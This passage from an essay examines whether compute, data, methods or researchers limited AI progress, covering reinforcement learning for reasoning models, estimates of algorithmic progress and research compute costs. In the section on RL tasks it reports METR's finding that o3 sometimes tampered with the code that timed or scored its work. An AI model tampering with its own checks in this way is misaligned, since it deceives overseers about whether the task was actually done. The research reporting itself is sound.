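3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each of those scores +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

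This training method doesn't require people to write out reasoning for the model to copy. Over many rounds, DeepSeek's model began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, because attempts that did so were right more often. A version trained this way directly from V3's base model, with no worked examples, raised its score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek later reported that turning V3's base model into R1 took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or about 5% of what V3 took. A laboratory with a good base model could therefore have made this jump with very few extra chips and no more web text if it had known how. This is the best evidence that methods were the limiting input before late 2024. The base model still had to be good, because pretraining and post-training are complements. As Raschka puts it, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training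 lets it access that knowledge.

The timing of the acceleration also suggests that methods were the limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at around the time reasoning models appeared, but laboratories also began to use more compute on each answer in the same few months, so the acceleration can't all be attributed to RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suspects that both jumps were caused by large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later. If chips or text had been the limit, the two companies should have sped up at about the same time, because they bought similar hardware and drew on the same web text. However, the data for individual companies are sparse, and other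 people attribute Anthropic's jump to AI agents helping with its research.

In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster but indices of capability showed no matching change in trend, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Three METR researchers suggested in a December note that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work out an answer. On this view, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis, progress of the second kind raised test scores while pretraining was flat. Kaplan similarly says that large-scale RL greatly improved what Anthropic's models could do but hardly changed their loss.

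### Labels again, in the form of tasks

Once several laboratories knew the method, they needed problems to train on. Not just any problem will do. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a group of 16 attempts, the chance of a mixed result depends on how often the model solves the problem:

| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance that 16 attempts give a mixed result |
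|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

Useful problems are neither far too hard nor too easy for the current model. As the model improves, these problems become too easy, and the laboratory has to find harder ones. A page of text stays useful for longer, since even a strong model can't predict every token on it.

Each problem also needs a reliable check, which brings back the labelling problem that ImageNet solved with crowd workers. A worker could decide in about a second whether a photograph showed a whippet, but to turn a piece of software work into an RL task, someone has to supply a working copy of the program, describe the required change, and write tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. A model trained with badly written tests learns to cheat. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 sometimes tampered with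 the code that timed or scored its work instead of doing the task.

Each example also provides little information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, even if the attempt took thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides a correct answer for every token.

Mechanize, a company whose founders include Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argued in 2025 that RL tasks were scarce. It estimated that R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which a person could work through in about six years at five minutes each. Writing out the text that GPT-3 trained on would take tens of thousands of years. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it had an interest in saying that laboratories needed more of them, but the laboratories' behaviour supports the claim. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments,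 the simulated workplaces in which models attempt tasks. DeepSeek dealt with the shortage by having models build tasks, and its report on V3.2 describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts made this way.

Progress was also uneven, as one would expect if tasks were in short supply. WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI saw no acceleration, gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training had not focused on such conditions. Progress was much stronger in mathematics and ordinary programming, where answers are easy to check.

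Compute also limited RL, because every attempt at a task uses some. OpenAI said that it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Such growth is easy only while RL is a small part of the compute budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that by mid-2025 RL had almost caught up with pretraining in compute for xAI's model Grok 4. If so, some of that year's acceleration came from a one-time catch-up, and further growth in RL would need more chips as well as more tasks.

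### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

RL also changed how large a model it made sense to train. In September 2025, researchers at Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released the month before, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used far more than the last. The comparison rests on estimates because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. The researchers argued that in 2025 OpenAI could gain more by adding RL to a smaller model than by pretraining another giant one. Attempts at RL tasks take less compute with a smaller model, and preparing RL for a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken time that OpenAI didn't have with competitors close behind. They expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs as its supply of chips grew.

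In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. That ceiling is only about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. If the largest runs had kept doubling every ten months, the pace Sevilla and colleagues found up to 2022, a leading model in early 2026 would have used around 4 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that capabilities had grown in recent years mainly because of progress in algorithms.

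Anthropic may still have been short of chips. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and laboratories need it for experiments and for serving customers as well as for final training runs. But the disclosure weakens a common argument from 2023 to 2025, that the laboratory capable of the largest training run will have the best model.

An American laboratory in 2023 would probably have gained more from R1's training recipe than from twice as many chips, because the recipe needed so little compute. By mid-2025 the recipe was public, and both more good tasks and more compute to train on them would have helped. It is hard to say which would have helped more.

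## How much of the progress since 2012 came from each input?

Between 2014 and 2023, the compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold, and methods and data also improved. Several groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed to progress. In estimates for image recognition, better methods and more compute contributed about equally. In the best-known estimate for language, most of the progress came from scale. Researchers still disagree widely about how fast methods improved, and about how much of the progress attributed to better methods really came from better data.

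### Measuring a compute-efficiency gain

To measure a new method's compute-efficiency gain directly, a researcher trains networks with the old and new methods at several levels of compute and plots a curve of loss against compute for each method. The researcher then picks a loss that both methods reach and reads off how much compute each needed. If the old method took 8 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^18, the gain is fourfold.

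The result can depend on which loss the researcher picks. If the two curves are parallel on logarithmic scales, the gain is fourfold at every loss, but if the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. The old method may also never reach a very demanding target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. Early networks might not have reached 88% with any amount of compute, so nearly all of that gain counts as better methods. Hernandez and Brown had used AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target for later networks, which helps explain why they found a halving time of 16 months.

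The other approach is to collect published results and fit a formula that predicts performance from compute, data and publication date. Any improvement over time that compute and data don't explain counts as better methods. This approach covers the large models that companies built, which few researchers could afford to retrain. But "methods" then includes everything else that improved over the years, such as cleaner training text or more favourable ways of running the test.

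### Sharing credit between inputs that work together

When inputs are complements, as in the invented formula Y = 2/(1/C + 1/D), the credit each input gets depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose compute (C) grows from 1 to 100 while data (D) grows from 1 to 10. Y rises from 1 to 18.18, a gain of 17.18.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute raised first | 0.98 | 16.20 |
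| Data raised first | 16.36 | 0.82 |
| Average of the two | 8.67 | 8.51 |

The average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It averages each input's contribution over all six possible orders of the three inputs. The shares always add up to the whole gain, and inputs with identical effects get identical credit. However, the rule requires the formula to predict the results of combinations that nobody tried, such as a network with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2022.

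### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu extended Thompson and colleagues' collection of 124 image recognition models. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. Effective compute and effective data each rise with the amount actually used and with the calendar year, which stands in for better methods. The table gives the Shapley shares for some of the model pairs they compared.

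| From | To | Fall in error (points) | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 (a refined ResNet) | 24.0 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e (a large image Transformer) | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 13.8 | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L (a large ResNet) | 6.6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all pairs, methods account for 25% to 71% of the improvement and compute for 29% to 50%. In pairs where the training set grew, data accounts for 12% to 28%. Methods mattered most in the early years, when better architectures such as ResNet were removing the limits on depth, and compute mattered more later.

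Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better methods doubled effective compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear sign that methods made better use of a given number of photographs. Their central estimate was an improvement of 38% a year, but the interval ran from −47% to +134%, so it doesn't contradict Wightman and colleagues' evidence that a better training recipe got much more out of the same images. The share for data is the least certain of the three. Without extra assumptions to keep the estimates plausible, about one in twenty resampled versions of the collection gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

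### Language models and the 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula so that each parameter and each token became more effective by a constant percentage every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

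If the halving time stayed at about this length for the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the gain was about 22,000-fold. (Later writers often date the same figure from 2012.) Multiplying this by the million-fold growth in actual compute implies that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from using more compute.

Scale gets even more of the credit in the Shapley analysis, with 60% to 95% of the improvement attributed to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to methods. Between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, 49% of the improvement is attributed to more parameters, 32% to more text, 17% to more efficient use of text and 2% to more efficient use of parameters. The share for methods is 41% between 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 5% between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-2. Ho and colleagues call all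 the scaling "compute scaling", because processing more text takes more compute. Their term therefore includes the gain from more text, which has to be separated out to compare the effects of text and compute.

Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and warned that they had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their collection. They could not distinguish better data from better use of data. They estimated the gain from the Transformer at only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, which left most of the total to many smaller improvements that they could not identify.

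Their formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and could distort the result, because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also gather the most text. Their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole gain to the text, so progress in methods looks slower than it was. Conversely, a laboratory with better methods might beat its rivals with a modest amount of text and see no reason to collect more. The formula would then understate the effect of text and overstate progress in methods.

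One comparison suggests the second error is larger. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, the part of the loss due to limited text falls in proportion to D^−0.37, where D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the tokens cuts it by about 23%. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the exponent is about 0.04, and doubling the tokens cuts it by only 3%. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent. If the exponent is nine times too small, the rate is about nine times too high. Because gains compound, correcting the rate would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

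Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their collection. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when better methods coincided with more text, and at 93% when they coincided with less. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which nobody has measured. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

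### Adding the inventions up one by one

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain through ablation experiments on the main inventions. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

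| Modern component | Older equivalent | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of layers | Rescaling after each block | 1.87 |
| Adam-type rule for updating the weights | Plain gradient steps | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the size of the steps | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

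Even these modest gains overstate the total when multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older components at once. The separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. The parts of each design suit one another, so removing any one of them does more harm than its share of the improvement. Ablation measures each component's gain as if it had been added last, whereas a Shapley value averages that gain over every order in which the components could be added.

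Replacing the whole modern Transformer with an LSTM raised the compute needed by a factor of 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested. The estimated gains were twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, the four factors come to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

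They proposed that some inventions improve efficiency more at larger scale. To test this, they trained LSTMs with up to 11 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The retro and modern Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the gain from the smaller inventions between them did not grow with scale.

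The second scale-dependent change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction mathematically. The original advice wasted little compute at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but more in larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading model of 2023. They estimated a 725-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained on the 2020 advice, 3.7-fold from correcting that advice, and 2.6-fold from everything else. The product is about 6,930, the total they gave at ICML in 2026. In a revision that November, they raised the two measured gaps to 7.9 and 29 and lowered the total to 3,360. The Transformer and the corrected advice, whose gains depend on scale, still accounted for 88% of the total on a logarithmic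 scale.

This extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the result depends heavily on the slope. Between the two measured points, compute grew 30-fold and the Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.42. By a rough calculation, extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives an advantage of about 6,000. An exponent of 0.32, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.42 in a few small, noisy runs, gives about 1,700. Gundlach and colleagues' range for the total is 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 they set out to explain.

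The study may overstate the Transformer's advantage, because researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs. A well-tuned LSTM might reduce it. The study's compute figure, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, comes from a trend line through notable models, and GPT-3 used about 25 times as much in 2020. If the advantage keeps growing with compute, it was larger than estimated for the biggest models.

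### Progress without new inventions

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an estimate like Ho's can show methods improving in years when nobody invents a new one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose laboratories switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then change only the amount of compute, which they keep increasing until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold over that range of compute, the yearly figures will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018.

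The measured rate therefore depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers would improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series would keep a constant twofold advantage, so it would show no improvement.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would lead to this mistake. Their collection includes models trained in different years with similar compute, and if the later ones were no better, the formula should show no progress. This is a fair point in principle, but newer models in the data mostly used more compute, as the commenter acknowledged, so there is little data for separating the effect of a model's year from the effect of its compute.

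Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the corrected advice on model size, add up to about a tenfold gain, or some 30% a year. His earlier guess was three to five times, which he raised after readers pointed out inventions he had missed. One reader listed many features of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and one of the paper's authors replied that these features came after the period they were studying.

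### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han ran experiments on datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection from that year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. They then used a factorial design, training models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Because loss can't be used to compare models trained on different text, they scored each model on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

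At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two worked mostly independently, since adding an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. We can therefore divide the credit much more reliably than we could for inputs that strengthen each other, because the order in which we add the improvements hardly matters.

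The gain came from better text rather than more of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection, OpenWebText, already had about 9 billion. OpenWebText consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, Ultra-FineWeb, started from a far larger part of the web and used a trained classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

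Patel and Han think that both results may be misleading for large models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one may be able to train on mediocre text without harm. Strict filtering would also force the developer of a large model to train on the same text many times. The figure for recipes leaves out what Patel and Han consider the main benefit of architecture work, which appears only at large scale. They also did not test text written by other models. Their experiment starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study, which came earlier.

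Others had argued for the importance of data before this experiment. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho credits the best argument to Beren Millidge, who points out that developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks on which people judge models. Small models trained on such text, such as Microsoft's Phi series, perform far better than expected for their compute. Companies have also paid heavily for data, and Surge AI, which supplies labelled data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Ho finds this persuasive but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on machine-written text still find very fast progress.

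Data can't explain much of the 22,000-fold figure. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of ordinary prose, and Byrnes argues that better training data lowers such a loss only slightly but greatly improves scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers will therefore tend to credit data if they measure progress by test scores, and architecture and scale if they measure it by loss.

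Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to separate the quality of data from the way developers use it. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a network of GPT-2's smallest size, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The text collection and model size are also fixed, so any improvement comes from methods. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 30-fold in total. Some of the winning methods probably work only at this size or only in this contest.

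The contest does not directly measure gains from data, so Gundlach compared the original GPT-2 with later copies by Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens by repeating a small collection many times. Karpathy's copy of the largest version matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. His copy of the smallest version needed fewer than 10 billion. These gains are more than threefold and tenfold, but Gundlach attributes only a two- to fourfold gain to the quality of the text. He attributes the rest to using a larger collection, repeating it less and choosing a better ratio of tokens to parameters.

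For the smallest model, the ratio of tokens to parameters probably matters more than repetition. At 100 billion tokens, OpenAI would have used about 800 tokens per parameter, 40 times what Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. Text repeated for ten passes, by contrast, keeps most of its value under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. All these figures are uncertain because OpenAI never said how many passes it made, and outside estimates range from about 10 to 100.

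Gundlach's estimate for quality is well below the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found. The two studies used different text collections and tests, and educational text may happen to suit HellaSwag. Other evidence fits either figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web collections were within a factor of three of one another, while the makers of the best collection claimed a tenfold gain.

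### How far apart are the estimates?

The yearly rates in the table are averages over each period.

| Estimate | Period | What improved | Compute (FLOP) | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | Methods and data quality | Published models of all sizes | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 2012–2023 | Methods | About 10^22, extrapolated | 3,360 | 2.1 |
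| Gundlach, speedrun | 2019–2026 | Methods | About 10^18 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han, recipes | 2019–2025 | Methods | 10^19 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, data | 2019–2025 | Data quality | 10^19 | 12 | 1.5 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study covers. The first two include the switch to the Transformer and apply to large models, while the others start after the switch and apply to small ones. Patel and Han's two gains multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is not far from Gundlach and colleagues' rate, even though the two studies measure almost entirely different improvements.

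Ho's best guess in 2026 was higher than any of these, at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though unlike the others it includes post-training. He was uneasy about it because a tenfold yearly gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 implies a million-fold improvement, and the two designs do not look that different. He also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Inventions that help only with more compute can't explain that, so he thought better data was the more likely cause. Estimates for recent models also rely on outsiders' guesses about compute. Kaplan remarked that those guesses were too high for Anthropic, which suggests that methods and data deserve more credit than they have received.

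The shares of progress from compute and methods vary less than the estimated total gains from methods. If actual compute grew a million-fold, compute accounts for 69% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale under Gundlach and colleagues' lowest total for methods, 485-fold, and 57% under their highest, 35,860-fold. Only Whitfill's most drastic correction, which leaves methods with a threefold gain, would change the shares substantially, raising that of compute to over 90%.

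### Why a large share does not make an input binding

The input that produced past gains may not be the one that limits progress now, so the fact that compute gets most of the credit for progress in language does not show that it was the limiting input. In the invented example, compute's Shapley value is slightly more than half of the gain, but at the end of that growth, doubling compute again would raise Y by only 5%, while doubling the data would raise it by 83%.

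An input can have limited progress even if its share of the progress is zero. Data gets no credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 because both were trained on the same photographs, and that would be true even if more photographs would have greatly improved the results. Only an experiment that varies the amount of data, like Sun and colleagues', could show whether they would have.

The shares are even harder to interpret when an invention's benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 725-fold gain, but most of it appeared only because laboratories later used vastly more compute. Without that growth, switching to the Transformer would have produced a gain of about sixfold. The extra compute would also have achieved far less without the switch. A laboratory that was short of money in 2016 could have gained most from the new architecture. By 2020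 every leading laboratory already had it and had to buy more compute to get more out of it. The Transformer's historical share is a single figure, so it does not show this change in what a laboratory needed next.

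## Were researchers and their experiments the limit throughout?

Every shortage described so far eased when somebody had an idea and followed it up. Li collected photographs on a scale her colleagues thought excessive, Raina and colleagues worked out how to keep a network's weights on a graphics card, and Hoffmann and colleagues doubted a formula that several laboratories had followed. The scarce input may therefore always have been people able to find and test ideas, even though the limit seemed to shift between data, compute and methods.

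Researchers were the limiting input if 10% more of them, with the same chips and data, would have sped up progress more than 10% more of any other input. The fact that all progress requires researchers doesn't establish this. Testing an idea also takes compute, so progress could have been limited by the number of experiments researchers could run rather than by the number of researchers.

### Methods that came late

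Several new methods appeared years after the machines and data they needed were available, which suggests that something other than chips or data was sometimes the limit.

| Method | Published | What would have been enough to run it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider random starting weights | 2010 | An ordinary processor of 2006 | 4 years or more |
| Residual connections (50 layers) | 2015 | AlexNet's two graphics cards and its photographs, for five or six weeks | About 3 years |
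| Short training recipe for the same network | 2021 | The machines and photographs of 2015 | About 6 years |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | Perhaps a base model like GPT-4, finished in 2022 | Up to 2 years |

These delays make the shortage of people look worse than it was, because most inventions depend on earlier ones. The residual networks of 2015 used batch normalisation, which was only months old, and the recipe of 2021 combined six years of other groups' findings. More researchers would have shortened the delays only if they had worked on the missing steps. They might instead have duplicated each other's work, as the inventors of highway networks and residual networks nearly did.

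The table also leaves out the failed designs that researchers had to try along the way.

### What researchers said in 2022

In 2022 Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what limits their work. They published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gave a more detailed analysis.

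The team listed 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, from less than 2% of the people listed. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of your most significant project? | 90% | 52% | 51% |
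| First spending priority if your project's budget doubled? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

The first question is weak evidence, since few people would call their own skills unimportant. The second is closer to the definition of a binding input, although it compares the value of an extra dollar rather than an extra percent. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

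The survey's respondents ranked the inputs differently when asked about the whole field. 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, compared with 47% for data, 32% for more researchers and 31% for better algorithms. For the next decade, better algorithms came first with 53%, and compute fell to 40%.

Many of the same people therefore thought that talent mattered most to their own work and compute mattered most to the field's progress. Both can be true if a small number of projects with a lot of compute produced most of the progress. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits work on large general-purpose models, but say that this affects a small minority of researchers. That minority built GPT-3 and Gopher, so a survey that counts all researchers equally provides little evidence about what limited the leading models.

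Academic and industry researchers differed less than the CSET team had expected from public debate. Academics had spent much less money on their most compute-intensive projects but reported similar hours on graphics processors. They may still have used less compute, because their chips may have been slower. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Yet they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would hold back their future work, and most did not see it as a major reason to leave for industry.

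Heavy and light users of compute differed more clearly. Heavy users worried more about having enough, and the academics among them worried most. People may also have avoided the constraint through their choice of what to study. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Such a researcher would never report rejecting a project for lack of compute, even if compute determined their choice of field.

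### What experiments cost

At the largest laboratories, experiments used far more compute than the training runs that produced released models. Using figures that OpenAI had shown investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers.

GPT-4.5 had the most expensive final training run. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, or 8% of the $5 billion. With every figure at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total. The other released models were much cheaper. Epoch AI's high estimate of GPT-4o's training compute comes to around $80 million, at $2 per chip per hour and a third of the chip's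 top speed.

On the middle estimates, roughly nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute therefore went to experiments, trial runs before a large training run, models it never released, and other work outside the final runs. The total is uncertain because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. But these uncertainties are too small to account for the gap between final runs and everything else.

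This spending does not show that each successful idea needed a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
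|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into tokens | 2016 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale a layer's numbers | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, a way to split a model's memory across chips | 2020 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

The Transformer experiments took about 80 times AlexNet's training compute, or slightly more by Vaswani and colleagues' own figures. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would have taken 14 months to run them, but sixteen such cards would have taken less than two months. A well-equipped university group could have afforded sixteen cards in 2012, so the missing idea was a bigger limit than compute.

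Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed with limited compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half, even though eight H100s are almost a hundred times as fast as the Transformer team's machine. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these, like ZeRO, still needed many chips for a short test.

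Barnett counts only published experiments, and OpenAI's budget suggests how much this count might omit. The inventors of a method may have tried dozens of others that failed, and later teams often had to check that it still worked in larger models. On the other hand, researchers would have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones sooner if they had had less compute, so they used more than they needed.

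For innovations that took significant compute to develop, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. Some good ideas could still be tested on one machine in the 2020s, but the typical good idea cost much more to develop than in 2017.

### Could more compute have replaced researchers?

If a laboratory can make up for having few researchers by running more experiments, a shortage of people matters less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. In their model, progress in algorithms depends on research effort F, which combines research compute K and labour L:

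F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The harmonic mean used earlier for compute and data has σ = 0.5, and the formula √(C × D) has σ = 1.

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. A company that minimises its costs will respond to cheaper compute by using more of it per researcher, and the size of the response depends on σ:

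ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the cost of a researcher and r the price of a unit of compute. They fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

| How the model counts compute | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.58 | 0.34 | Substitutes |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Complements |

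With σ = 2.58, companies would use six times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. In the model, σ can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results disagree because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose an operation becomes half as expensive, but an experiment on the largest models needs ten times as many operations. That experiment then costs five times as much. As operations became cheaper, companies bought far more of them per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But companies also spent a growing share of their budgets on compute while large experiments became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they could not do without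 large experiments.

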